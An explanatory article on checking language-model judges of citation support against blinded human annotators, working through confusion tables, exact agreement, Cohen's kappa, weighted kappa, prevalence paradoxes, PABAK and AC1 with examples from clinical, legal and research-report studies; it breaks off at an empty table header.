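# Validating a language-model judge of citation quality against blinded human annotators

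## What an automated judge of citations does and how it is checked

Many AI systems now cite sources so that readers can check their answers. These include search assistants such as Perplexity, "deep research" agents that compile long reports from the web, and question-answering tools for clinicians. Developers and researchers who want to measure how often the sources support the claims have more claims than people can read, so they commonly use a second language model, the judge, to grade the citations. The judge receives one claim and its cited source and returns a verdict on whether the source supports the claim.

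Because automated judges make mistakes, researchers test them before relying on them. They have people label a sample of claims without seeing the judge's verdicts, then compare the two sets of labels. The sample usually contains between a few dozen and a few hundred claims, and the result is usually a single number for agreement. If that number is high, researchers use the judge to grade thousands of claims that no person will review.

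### What makes a citation good

"Citation quality" covers several properties, and a citation can have one without the others. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, scored three of them separately on research reports from 14 language models: whether the link works, meaning that the web address returns readable content; whether the source is on topic; and whether the source supports the particular facts, numbers and dates in the claim. Among the leading commercial models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of sources were on topic, but only 39% to 77% of citations passed the check on facts. For GPT-5.4, the three figures were 100%, 93.7% and 47.7%. When the researchers let the same model make up to 150 tool calls instead of 2, its score on facts fell from 79% to 17%, while its scores on links and topics stayed above 95%, so a reader who only opened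 the links and skimmed the sources would not have noticed the problem.

A simple program can test whether a link works, but judging whether the source supports the statement requires reading both. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people grade citations on three levels of support, which later studies have largely kept. Full support means that the source backs everything in the statement. Partial support means that it backs some of the statement, while the rest is missing from the source or conflicts with it. No support means that it backs none of the statement.

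The middle grade, partial support, is very common. In *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 14 language models answered 222 synthetic clinical questions from four American guidelines on cardiovascular disease and diabetes, with a word-for-word quote attached to every claim. One model wrote that a patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin, 81 mg daily from 12 weeks' gestation, to lower her risk of preeclampsia. The quote contained the dose and the purpose but not the starting week, so the claim was graded as partially supported.

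Support differs from truth. A claim fully supported by an outdated guideline may be wrong, and a correct claim may carry a quote that fails to establish it. Support also differs from use, since a system can write a sentence from memory and attach a fitting source afterwards. The literature uses "faithfulness" for both support and actual reliance on the source. *A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses it for support. Here, "support" means that the source backs the claim, and "citation faithfulness" means that the system relied on the source.

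### From an answer to a score

A short answer from the clinical study shows how the grading works. The model claude-haiku-4.5 was writing about a 50-year-old man with high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease. Its first sentence gave his blood pressure target as below 130/80 and ended in a citation. Its second sentence, which had no citation, said this was a "Class I" recommendation, with strong evidence for the systolic figure and expert opinion for the diastolic one.

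The pipeline first splits the answer into claims. Zhang and colleagues remove the citation markers and record where each one stood, because punctuation inside a quote would otherwise create false sentence breaks. They then split the remaining prose into sentences and have a language model pick out those that make a checkable clinical claim. Both sentences in this answer do. The filter kept 568 of 574 sentences from gpt-5-mini but only 345 of 792 from claude-haiku-4.5, which often put guideline text directly into its answers and left few claims in its own words. Sentences are a rough unit, because one sentence can hold several claims, each with a different source. Liu and colleagues used them anyway, arguing that linguists have no clear definition of a claim.

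The next step is to match each claim with its citation. Zhang and colleagues credit a citation to the nearest claim sentence before it. Onweller and colleagues credit it to all the preceding sentences in the passage that have no citation of their own. Both rules credit a citation only to text that comes before it, so the second sentence about the kidney patient stays uncited. In other answers, how far back a citation reaches matters a great deal. The model gpt-4.1-mini tended to group its citations at the end, and they covered 49.6% of its claims when each could reach back one claim sentence and 83.5% when each could reach back three.

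The pipeline then fetches the source text, which may be a whole web page, a passage of a few hundred characters, or only the quote that the system supplied. In the clinical study, a program first checked whether each quote occurred in the guideline, allowing for small differences in formatting; 69.0% of the quotes from claude-haiku-4.5 passed, as did all of those from claude-opus-5. The amount of text the judge sees can change the result greatly. Judged on their quotes alone, 37.1% of the claims from claude-opus-5 had full support. When the researchers searched for the missing evidence in the guideline sections that the model had been given, the figure rose to 85.1%. Both figures are valid, but the first measures how often a reader can verify a claim from its quote alone, while the second also counts claims whose evidence was elsewhere in those sections.

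In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) gave the model GPT-4o a statement and one cited passage. (TREC is a long-running evaluation campaign for search technology; RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means that a system looks up documents before it answers.) Their prompt suggests testing whether one could accurately put "according to the citation" before the statement, and it allows only the replies full, partial or no support, without explanation. The clinical judge, a model called deepseek-v4-flash, gets longer instructions. It is also given the original question, but only as context, never as evidence. Before giving a verdict, it must write out its reasoning and copy the words in the quote that support the claim. It has a separate verdict for contradiction, and when it cannot decide between two verdicts, it must choose the one that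 gives the claim less credit. The researchers run it three times on each claim and take the majority verdict.

The last stage turns the verdicts into scores, usually precision and recall. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support their statement. *Citation recall* is the share of statements that are supported by their citations. Suppose the quote about the kidney patient does establish the target of 130/80. The answer then has two statements and one citation, which supports one of them, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5. Precision falls when a system cites too much, and recall falls when it cites too little.

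Partial support complicates the sums. Thakur and colleagues give it half credit, and illustrate the effect with an answer of three sentences:

| Sentence | Citation | Verdict | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Passage 1 | Partial support | 0.5 |
| Second | Passage 2 | Full support | 1 |
| Third | None | No support | 0 |

The credits add up to 1.5. Dividing by the two citations gives a precision of 0.75, and dividing by the three sentences gives a recall of 0.5. The rules of Liu and colleagues are stricter. Only full support counts towards recall, and a partly supporting citation counts towards precision only if all the citations on that sentence together give full support and none of them does so alone. For example, a sentence might claim that cycling is good for the heart and lowers cholesterol, and cite a different source for each claim. Under these rules, the same three sentences have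 a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1/3.

On real data, a model's score can vary greatly with how partial support is counted. Of the 645 claims from claude-opus-5 that had at least one genuine quote, the judge rated 244 as fully supported, 399 as partially supported and 2 as unsupported. The model therefore scores 37.8% if only full support counts, 99.7% if partial support counts equally, and about 69% if partial support gets half credit. The first and last of these scores depend almost entirely on where the judge draws the line between full and partial support.

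### Where the task came from

People did this grading before machines did. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) set out a framework called Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. An annotator first decides whether the sentence is interpretable in its context, and then whether a generic hearer would agree that "According to P, s", where P is the source and s the sentence. In one example, the sentence says that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out, while the source gives only his date of birth and the month of release. The sentence still passes, because the test allows the reader to work out his age from those dates. The phrase "according to the citation", used with GPT-4o in the TREC study, derives from this test.

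Human grading is slow, however. Liu and colleagues used it to audit four commercial search engines in early 2023, and found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the generated sentences. Their 34 annotators took about four minutes to grade each answer with citations, and were paid a dollar per answer. At that pace, a thousand answers take about 67 hours, and each new version of a system has to be graded again. Even with the resources of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the TREC study could have people check only the first citation in each sentence, for 36 topics.

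The first automatic scorers were entailment models, which are comparatively small language models trained to decide whether one text, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. With the source as premise and the claim as hypothesis, the model judges whether the source supports the claim. *RARR* (2022), which describes a system for revising generated text to fit evidence found on the web, used an entailment model called AutoAIS. Its scores tracked human ratings well, though it was somewhat prone to passing sentences that people had rejected. In *Attributed Question Answering*, Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022) also found a strong correlation between AutoAIS scores and human ratings, but they kept human ratings as the final measure of a system and recommended AutoAIS for use during development.

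*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) then introduced ALCE, the first benchmark to score citations automatically. Its recall test joins all the passages cited for a sentence and uses the entailment model to check whether the joined text implies the sentence. Its precision test removes citations one at a time and counts a citation as irrelevant if it cannot support the sentence alone and the remaining citations still support the sentence without it. The model's verdicts matched the human labels 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. The paper attributes part of the disagreement on precision to the model's inability to give a verdict of partial support.

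Zhang, Yuan and colleagues ran seven automatic metrics on 12,681 pairs of statements and citations that people had labelled for the search-engine audit, 1,445 of them as partial support. The best metrics could tell full support from none but still struggled with partial support. Most of the metrics also accept at most 512 words, and many of the cited pages ran to thousands, so the researchers had to cut them into chunks. *ALiiCE* (2024) reports the same difficulty in ALCE, where joining several passages can exceed the entailment model's input limit and lead to a wrong verdict. AttrScore, a 2023 scheme described in *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025), goes beyond a yes-or-no verdict by separating citations that contradict a claim from those that merely fail to cover it.

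A general-purpose language model eases both problems because it can read a long passage, and researchers can change the grades by rewriting the prompt instead of training a new model. It also costs far less than an annotator and can grade every new system on the day it appears. Partial support remains difficult to judge, however, and Thakur and colleagues found that GPT-4o and people disagreed mainly on those cases.

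### How researchers check the judge

The share of claims rated as fully supported can depend on the judge. In the clinical study, deepseek-v4-flash rated 76.9% of the 527 quoted claims from gpt-5.4 as fully supported, while grok-4.3 read the same claims and quotes and rated 64.1% as fully supported. We can't tell from these percentages which judge is closer to the truth, and a third model would only add another set of ratings. A validation study therefore compares the judge's ratings with people's.

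Checking the judge starts with a sample of claim-citation pairs, either random or with the number of each kind fixed in advance. One or more people then label every pair on the same scale as the judge. They should not see the judge's verdicts, since people tend to agree with a verdict they have seen, and ideally they should not know which system wrote the answer. Some studies check the judge without this blinding. Onweller and colleagues, for example, calibrated theirs by manually reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts.

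With both sets of labels in hand, the researchers count how often each human label coincides with each verdict. The result is a *confusion table*. Here is an invented one for 100 pairs, with only two possible labels:

| | Judge: supported | Judge: not supported | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person: supported** | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| **Person: not supported** | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| **Column total** | 78 | 22 | 100 |

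The person and the judge gave the same label to the 72 pairs at the top left and the 14 at the bottom right. The 6 pairs at the bottom left are claims that the judge passed and the person rejected, and the 8 at the top right are the reverse. The row totals count the person's labels, and the column totals count the judge's. The *base rate* of a label is the share of pairs that truly carry it. Nobody has direct access to the truth, so the human labels stand in for it, and the base rate of support in this sample is 80/100, or 80%. The judge's figure of 78% is close to this, even though it disagrees with the person on 14 pairs, because the 6 claims it wrongly passed nearly offset the 8 it wrongly rejected.

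Real tables often have three labels. Zhang and colleagues drew 70 pairs, and two of the paper's authors labelled them independently without seeing the judge's verdicts. The first annotator's labels compare with the judge's as follows, where "neither" combines no support with contradiction:

| | Judge: full | Judge: partial | Judge: neither | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Annotator: full** | 30 | 4 | 0 | 34 |
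| **Annotator: partial** | 0 | 26 | 2 | 28 |
| **Annotator: neither** | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| **Column total** | 30 | 30 | 10 | 70 |

The column totals are round numbers because the researchers picked 30 claims that the judge had rated as having full support, 30 with partial support and 10 with neither. By the annotator's labels, 34 of the 70 pairs, or 49%, have full support, but that percentage partly reflects how the researchers chose the pairs and cannot stand for the models' answers in general. Across all 14 models, the judge rated 7,049 claims and found full support for 55%, partial support for 43% and neither for under 2%. The researchers had a good reason to raise the share of "neither" to 14% in the sample, as a purely random draw of 70 would probably have contained only one or two such claims, too few to test the judge on.

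The researchers use the table to compute the share of pairs on which the labels match, Cohen's kappa (which corrects for matches expected by chance), or a correlation between scores. In the clinical study, kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.858 between the judge and one annotator and 0.810 between the judge and the other. Zhang and colleagues considered this high agreement and based their main results on the judge's verdicts, which covered about a hundred times as many claims as the annotators had read.

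A kappa of 0.858 on 70 pairs might justify trusting a single verdict, trusting the 37.8% reported for claude-opus-5, or trusting only the finding that gpt-5.4 outscores that model by 39 points. It might also justify no more than the conclusion that the judge and two of the paper's authors read these 70 quotes in much the same way.

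## Exact agreement

Exact agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge and a person give the same label. Papers also call it observed agreement, percent agreement or accuracy. When a confusion table lists the labels in the same order on both sides, the matching pairs lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. *Beyond kappa*, a paper on agreement in medical diagnosis, defines the statistic as the sum of the cells on that diagonal, each expressed as a share of all pairs.

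In the clinical study by Zhang and colleagues, the first annotator matched the judge on 64 of 70 pairs (91.4%), the sum of the 30, 26 and 8 pairs on the diagonal of that annotator's table. The second annotator matched the judge on 62 pairs (88.6%).

These figures come from a fairly narrow reading task. GPT-4o-mini wrote the 222 questions, three for each of 74 subsections of the four guidelines: one asking for a fact, one describing a patient, and one asking how to discuss the options with a patient. All 14 models received the same guideline sections for a given question and had to answer in two or three short sentences. Depending on the model, claims averaged 165 to 273 characters and quotes 108 to 204, so a typical pair fits in a few lines. The 91.4% therefore doesn't indicate how often the same judge would match a person who had to search a long web page for the evidence.

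### Fewer labels give higher agreement

The "neither" label merges contradiction with no support. This makes little difference, because the clinical judge found only 2 contradictions among 7,049 claims. Other mergers change exact agreement more. The table below lists every pair of labels that the first annotator and the judge gave, and shows whether each pair counts as a match under three ways of grouping the labels.

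| Annotator | Judge | Pairs | Full, partial or neither | Full or not | At least partial or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 30 | Match | Match | Match |
| Partial | Partial | 26 | Match | Match | Match |
| Neither | Neither | 8 | Match | Match | Match |
| Full | Partial | 4 | Differ | Differ | Match |
| Partial | Neither | 2 | Differ | Match | Differ |
| **Exact agreement** | | 70 | 64 (91.4%) | 66 (94.3%) | 68 (97.1%) |

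Merging labels can raise exact agreement but never lower it, because pairs that matched before still match and some pairs that differed now fall into the same group. The judge's verdicts are the same in all three columns.

The right way to group the labels depends on which score the researchers publish. The 94.3% is relevant to Zhang and colleagues' strict rate, which counts only full support, and the 97.1% to their lenient rate, which also counts partial support. A score that gives half credit for partial support requires keeping all three labels separate.

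Some studies use only two labels from the start. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tests language models only on whether the cited page supports the proposition, using citations from US federal court opinions and briefs. The paper acknowledges that lawyers also consider whether the authority is binding, how closely its facts resemble the present case, and whether later decisions have overruled it. High agreement on whether the page supports the proposition doesn't show whether a model would agree with a lawyer on these other questions.

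Agreement rates are hard to compare between tasks with different numbers of labels. In *DeepScholar-Bench*, Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) had AI systems write the related-work sections of research papers and had a language model grade the results. The grader matched people 80% of the time on whether a source supports a claim, and 70% of the time on whether a section covers an essential fact. But the question about sources has two possible answers and the question about facts has three, so random guessing with equal odds would match people half the time on sources and a third of the time on facts. The grader may therefore be no worse at judging facts than at judging sources.

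Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *LegalCiteTrust*, give agreement both before and after a merger. Their judge grades citations in Chinese legal research reports on three points: whether the cited law or case exists, whether the report describes it faithfully (fidelity), and whether it supports the point for which the report cites it (applicability). The judge first picks a label and a fixed rule then turns the label into a score. For fidelity, "consistent" and "minor omission" both score 1, while a key omission scores 0.5 and a contradiction scores 0. A legal expert labelled a sample of the same items:

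| What the judge and expert assessed | Items | Same label | Same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to a law | 137 | 87.6% | 91.2% |
| Applicability of a law | 204 | 86.3% | 94.6% |
| Fidelity to a case | 65 | 87.7% | 96.9% |
| Average of all six kinds of judgement | 837 | 90.5% | 94.0% |

On fidelity to a case, the judge and the expert chose different labels for 8 of the 65 items, but for 6 of those 8 the two labels carry the same score. The ranking of systems uses only the scores, so only agreement on scores matters there. But Li and colleagues also pass the judge's findings to a model that revises the report, and the labels matter for that step because "minor omission" gives the model something to fix and "consistent" does not.

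A second expert also labelled the 137 items on fidelity to a law, and the two experts chose the same label for only 79.6% of them. The judge matched the first expert more often, on 87.6%. This comparison somewhat favours the judge, because the first expert had also led the work on the grading rules.

### What a judge would score without reading

A useful check on any agreement figure is to work out the score of a constant judge, one that ignores the texts and always gives the commonest label. Its exact agreement equals the base rate of that label. For the first annotator's 70 pairs, the comparison is as follows:

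| Labels | Real judge | Constant judge | Constant judge's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, partial or neither | 64 (91.4%) | 34 (48.6%) | Full |
| Full or not | 66 (94.3%) | 36 (51.4%) | Not full |
| At least partial or not | 68 (97.1%) | 62 (88.6%) | At least partial |

The real judge's highest agreement, 97.1%, is only 8.6 percentage points above the constant judge's, because the annotator found at least some support in all but 8 of the pairs. Its 91.4% agreement on three labels is 42.9 points above the constant judge's, which is much better evidence that the real judge can tell the labels apart.

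The constant judge, which always answers "at least partial", would do even better on a random sample of the models' claims. The real judge rated 6,929 of the 7,049 claims as at least partially supported, so the constant judge would match it 98.3% of the time.

A judge can also score well by rejecting every citation. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, planted so many errors in their test set that the sources support only 18.4% of the claims, so a judge that rejected every citation would be right 81.6% of the time. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) reports 74.9% agreement between two automated judges on 9,226 claims. Each of those judges found support for about half of the claims, so giving the same answer every time would have matched either of them only about half the time. The 74.9% is therefore stronger evidence of agreement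 than 81.6% would be on the first test set.

The check can reverse the order of results within a single paper. Patel and colleagues compared their grader with the majority vote of human annotators, all PhD students in computer science, on three tasks that do not involve citation support. Their published tables allow the same calculation:

| Task | Real judge | Constant judge |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two texts is better organised | 71.4% | 71.4% |
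| Whether a fact is vital | 83.3% | 66.7% |
| Whether a reference is important | 65.9% | 50.0% |

The judge's lowest exact agreement, 65.9%, is well above what a constant answer would achieve, but its 71.4% on organisation is no better than always choosing the AI system's text over the one by the paper's human authors. The judge and this constant answer make different kinds of mistakes on organisation, which exact agreement counts as equally wrong. All the judge's errors were ties where people had a preference, while the constant answer would have picked the wrong text every time people preferred the human one.

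### Why the full table should accompany the figure

Exact agreement is the share of pairs to which the judge and a human annotator gave the same label. In the clinical set, the first annotator agreed with the judge on 64 of 70 pairs (91.4%). This figure depends on the mix of cases, because agreement differed by verdict. The annotator agreed with all 30 verdicts of full support, 26 of the 30 verdicts of partial support, and 8 of the 10 verdicts of "neither".

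With those three rates, a reader can estimate agreement for another mix. If they hold for all 7,049 claims, weighting them by the shares of full, partial and "neither" verdicts gives an overall agreement of

0.554 × 100% + 0.429 × 86.7% + 0.017 × 80% ≈ 94%.

The estimate is rough, since the rates come from 10 to 30 pairs each, but nobody could make it from the 91.4% alone.

Different patterns of disagreement can also produce the same exact agreement. The first annotator matched the judge on 64 of 70 pairs and the second annotator on 64 of 70, so both comparisons give 91.4%. In all 6 disagreements with the judge, the judge gave the claim one step less credit than the annotator did. The 6 disagreements between the annotators went in both directions, and on one pair the first annotator chose "neither" where the second chose full support. Consistent strictness lowers every score the judge produces,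 whereas disagreements in both directions partly cancel out.

*Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits* gives a larger example. Two raters and a senior colleague each made 1,170 decisions about whether a listed reason for using a catheter applied to a patient. The first rater agreed with the senior colleague on 91.2% of the decisions and accepted 82% of the reasons that the senior colleague accepted. The second agreed on 94.0% of the decisions but accepted only 75% of those reasons. The published figures imply that the senior colleague accepted 133 of the 1,170 reasons, so a rater who rejected everything would have agreed on 88.6% of the decisions. With so few acceptances, a rater can miss a quarter of them and still have the higher overall agreement.

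The same thing could happen with citations when unsupported claims are rare. Patel and colleagues report 80% agreement on whether sources support claims, but they don't provide a confusion table. If people had found support for 80% of the claims in that sample, a judge could have reached 80% agreement by marking every claim as supported, and readers cannot rule this out.

### Does chance make exact agreement worthless?

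Some critics dismiss exact agreement because part of it may be luck. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, explains that observers who classify patients at random will still agree to some extent. Two people who toss fair coins to decide between "supported" and "not supported" will match half the time. If each instead says "supported" at random 90% of the time, they will agree on 82% of pairs without reading anything, because both will say "supported" on 81% and both will say "not supported" on 1%.

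This is a good reason to distrust a figure published alone, but a much weaker one when the full table is available, because the reader can then calculate how much agreement guessing would have produced. The count of matches is also useful in practice, whatever one assumes about guessing. The first annotator would have changed 6 of the judge's 70 verdicts, and someone deciding whether to let the judge replace a person needs to know that number.

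Correcting for chance, as Cohen's kappa does, requires an assumption about how people guess. The guide describes several common assumptions, including that every observer tosses a fair coin and that each observer guesses labels at their own usual rates. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* sets out the criticism that kappa unrealistically treats raters as if they always guessed. Two raters may label most cases positive because they correctly recognise that most of them are. Likewise, if nearly all quotes give their claims some support, a careful judge and a careful annotator will nearly always label them that way, and little of their agreement will be due to luck.

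Exact agreement and kappa can also serve different purposes. *Monitoring COVID-19 on Social Media*, which compares the ratings of three doctors, follows de Vet and colleagues in using the share of matches to measure agreement and kappa to measure reliability, meaning how well the ratings tell one case from another. If almost all citations are good, a judge that passes every citation agrees with people almost all the time, but it has no reliability in this sense because it never identifies a bad one.

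## Cohen's kappa

To allow for the matches that guessing alone would produce, the American psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960. The statistic is meant for two people who sort the same items into categories without consulting each other. It subtracts the matches expected by chance and divides the rest by the most that the raters could have achieved above chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

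Here p_o is exact agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when two raters always match, 0 when they match only as often as chance predicts, and negative when they match less often than that.

To estimate chance agreement, Cohen took each rater's own totals as given. For the 70 clinical pairs, this means multiplying the annotator's total for each label by the judge's total and dividing by 70:

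| Label | Annotator's total | Judge's total | Matches expected by chance | Actual matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 34 | 30 | 14.6 | 30 |
| Partial | 28 | 30 | 12.0 | 26 |
| Neither | 8 | 10 | 1.1 | 8 |
| **All** | 70 | 70 | 27.7 | 64 |

Chance agreement is 27.7/70, or 0.396, and exact agreement is 0.914. Kappa is therefore (0.914 − 0.396) / (1 − 0.396) = 0.858, the figure that Zhang and colleagues report. Counting disagreements gives the same answer. Chance would produce 42.3 disagreements and the table has 6, so kappa is 1 − 6/42.3 = 0.858.

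The annotator chose full support 34 times and the judge 30 times, so they had to disagree on at least 4 pairs. With these totals, kappa could not have exceeded 0.905.

Kappa is 0.885 when the labels are merged to show only whether a claim has full support, and 0.873 when they are merged to show only whether it has at least partial support. Exact agreement is higher for the second grouping, but chance alone would produce 78% agreement there.

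Kappa is undefined when both raters use the same single label for every item, because chance agreement is then 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. This happened in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), where two people checked language-model judges on batches of 15 items. The paper leaves kappa blank in those cases. Over all 240 comparisons between a judge and a person, agreement was 88% and kappa was 0.76.

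### Weighted kappa

Plain kappa counts every disagreement equally, whether the judge confuses full support with partial support or with none. In 1968 Cohen published a weighted version for cases where some disagreements are worse than others. It replaces the count of disagreements with a weighted sum:

weighted κ = 1 − (weighted disagreements observed) / (weighted disagreements expected by chance)

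The most common choice is quadratic weights, which square the distance between the labels. A one-step disagreement, such as full against partial, counts 1, and a two-step disagreement, full against neither, counts 4.

All 6 disagreements between the first clinical annotator and the judge were one step apart, so their weighted sum is 6. Chance would have produced 34.0 one-step and 8.3 two-step disagreements. Quadratic weights count a two-step disagreement as 4, so the weighted sum expected by chance is 34.0 + 4 × 8.3 = 67.1, and quadratic kappa is 1 − 6/67.1 = 0.911. This is higher than the plain kappa of 0.858 because none of the two-step disagreements expected by chance occurred. Linear weights, which count a two-step disagreement as 2, give 0.881.

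The two annotators have a plain kappa of 0.853, almost the same as the first annotator's with the judge. Their quadratic kappa is only 0.858 because their one disagreement between full support and neither counts as much as four smaller ones.

Quadratic weighting can even give a lower kappa than linear weighting when some of the disagreements are large. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of how well language models extract legal reasoning, reports a linear kappa of 0.91 and a quadratic kappa of 0.85 for two annotators on one of its citation counts.

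The weights should follow from the score that the researchers publish. If partial support earns half credit, mistaking full support for none changes the score twice as much as mistaking it for partial support, so linear weights fit. If only full support counts, confusing partial support with none does not affect the score, and plain kappa on two labels, full support or not, is better. It is hard to see which citation score would justify quadratic weights, which treat a two-step error as four times as serious as a one-step error. A paper that reports only the weighted kappa of 0.911 should name the weights, or readers may compare that figure with another paper's plain kappa.

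### The same judge at different base rates

Consider an invented judge that passes 90% of supported claims and rejects 70% of unsupported ones. Its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.70. Suppose it reads two samples of 1,000 pairs each, and that the human labels are correct:

| | Half supported | 95% supported |
|---|---|---|
| Supported, judge passes | 450 | 855 |
| Supported, judge rejects | 50 | 95 |
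| Unsupported, judge passes | 150 | 15 |
| Unsupported, judge rejects | 350 | 35 |
| **Exact agreement** | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| **Chance agreement** | 0.50 | 0.833 |
| **Kappa** | 0.60 | 0.34 |

Exact agreement rises by 9 points and kappa falls by almost half, although the judge's accuracy on each kind of claim is the same in both samples. If 99% of the pairs were supported, exact agreement would be 0.90 and kappa would be 0.10.

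A little algebra explains the fall. For a judge with fixed sensitivity and specificity, agreement above chance, p_o − p_e, equals

2 × base rate × (1 − base rate) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The last factor is 0.6 for this judge in every sample. The product of the base rate and its complement falls from 0.25 when half the pairs are supported to 0.0475 when 95% are. Kappa's denominator, 1 − p_e, also shrinks, but by a smaller proportion, so kappa falls.

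The two samples differ for someone who acts on the judge's verdicts. In the balanced sample, 350 of the judge's 400 rejections are correct, compared with only 35 of 130 in the other sample. An editor who deleted every rejected claim in the other sample would mostly be deleting good ones, so the lower kappa reflects a real problem even though the judge is no worse at assessing claims.

The way researchers draw a validation sample therefore affects both statistics. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) uses a judge to classify what people ask of chatbots, and 64.4% of the prompts fall into a single "not applicable" class. The researchers sampled the classes more evenly, and on that sample the judge matched one expert 75% of the time and another 72%. Reweighting to the natural mix of prompts would raise those figures to 89% and 78%. They report the lower figures because the dominant class would have inflated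 agreement.

The clinical sample also has a more even mix of verdicts than the models' answers. If the annotator's response to each kind of verdict stays the same, reweighting to all 7,049 claims raises the three-label kappa only from 0.86 to about 0.88. For whether a claim has at least partial support, the reweighted kappa would be about 0.89, but it would have been about 0.60 if the annotator had labelled just one of the 30 "partial" verdicts as "neither". Each of those verdicts represents about 100 claims in the full set, where claims with no support are so rare that even a small rate of missed ones lowers kappa sharply.

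### A low kappa with high agreement

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example, though it is unrelated to citations. The study uses a coding model's internal activity to extract short descriptions of what the model is about to do. A judge, claude-sonnet-4-6, then decides whether each description captures a substantial part of the code the model goes on to write. Twelve people checked 130 of these descriptions, as did a second judge, gpt-5. The people answered YES for 122 and something else for 8.

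| | claude-sonnet-4-6 | gpt-5 | Always YES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement with people | 96.2% | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| YES cases found | 119 of 122 | 121 of 122 | 122 of 122 |
| Other cases found | 6 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Kappa | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0 |

The two judges differ by only 2.4 points in exact agreement but differ widely in kappa. A program that always answered YES would match the human annotators at the same rate as gpt-5. The paper's main results use verdicts from claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the higher kappa, and the paper's table gives separate rates for YES and other cases.

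In 1990, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti called such results a paradox. When one label dominates, chance agreement as Cohen defined it approaches 1, so raters who agree on almost everything can have a kappa near zero. In their view, the raters have done well and the correction for chance is at fault.

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, illustrates the problem with an example in which two raters classify 125 people as having a trait or not. Both raters say "yes" for 118 people, only the first says "yes" for 5, and only the second says "yes" for 2. Exact agreement is 94.4%, yet Cohen's kappa is −0.02. Gwet considers this counterintuitive because the raters should count as highly reliable.

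But the table also supports the opposite reading. The raters said "no" 7 times between them and never about the same person. The data give no evidence that their "no" labels are useful, so a kappa near zero is a fair description if the study is meant to find people without the trait. A citation judge usually has a similar purpose, which is to find the few bad citations among many good ones. Because gpt-5 missed 7 of the 8 exceptions, its kappa of 0.18 correctly indicates that it does this poorly.

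However, a judge with a low kappa can still catch most of the rare class. When 99% of claims are supported, the invented judge has a kappa of 0.10, lower than gpt-5's, but catches 70% of the unsupported claims. Its kappa is low because it also rejects many supported claims, which greatly outnumber the unsupported ones. Someone who saw only the two kappas might choose the wrong judge for finding errors.

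A kappa of 0 can simply mean that the human labels in the sample are all the same. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) gives an example from RewardBench, a benchmark of paired answers in which one is known to be better. Its standard loading program always puts the better answer in position A, so the human label is always A and every judge has a kappa of 0, however often it picks correctly. When the researchers shuffled the positions, their judges' kappas ranged from 0.616 to 0.898.

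Feinstein and Cicchetti described a second paradox, which concerns the raters' totals. Suppose a person and a judge both pass 70 of 100 claims, both reject 10, and disagree on 20. If the disagreements split evenly, kappa is 0.375. If the judge rejects all 20 and the person passes them, kappa is 0.412. The one-sided judge has the higher kappa, although it would report that 70% of claims are supported and the person would report 90%. The judge with balanced errors would match the person's figure of 80%. *Paradoxical Behaviors of Cohen's Kappa* analyzes both effects in two-label tables in terms of how the row and column totals relate. The second effect is arguably more troubling for a judge of citation rates, because a systematic error slightly raises kappa.

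### PABAK and AC1

Researchers who find kappa too low under a skewed base rate often report one of two alternatives. Both use the same formula as kappa but estimate chance agreement differently.

The prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, assumes that all labels are equally likely by chance. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) states that it assumes equal prevalence of the classes and no difference in how often the raters use each label. Chance agreement is then 1/k with k labels. With two labels it is 0.5, and PABAK reduces to 2p_o − 1. PABAK is therefore exact agreement on another scale. On a given set of labels, it ranks judges in the same order as exact agreement and provides no additional information.

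Gwet's AC1 models guessing differently. It assumes that a rater either knows the right label or picks one of the two at random. Raters can agree by chance only when at least one of them guesses, and they then agree half the time. How often raters guess can't be observed, so the formula estimates it from how evenly the labels divide. If p is the average share of items that the two raters put in one class, the estimated share of items on which at least one rater guesses is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 for an even split and close to 0 when nearly all the labels are the same. Chance agreement is half of this, 2p(1 − p).

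At a 95% base rate, the average share of passes for the invented judge and the human labels is 0.91. AC1 then uses a chance agreement of 2 × 0.91 × 0.09 = 0.16, where kappa uses 0.83. With more than two labels the formula is similar, and *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that its chance agreement can never exceed 0.5. The following table applies all three coefficients to the cases above and to two people who say "supported" at random 90% of the time:

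| Case | Exact agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
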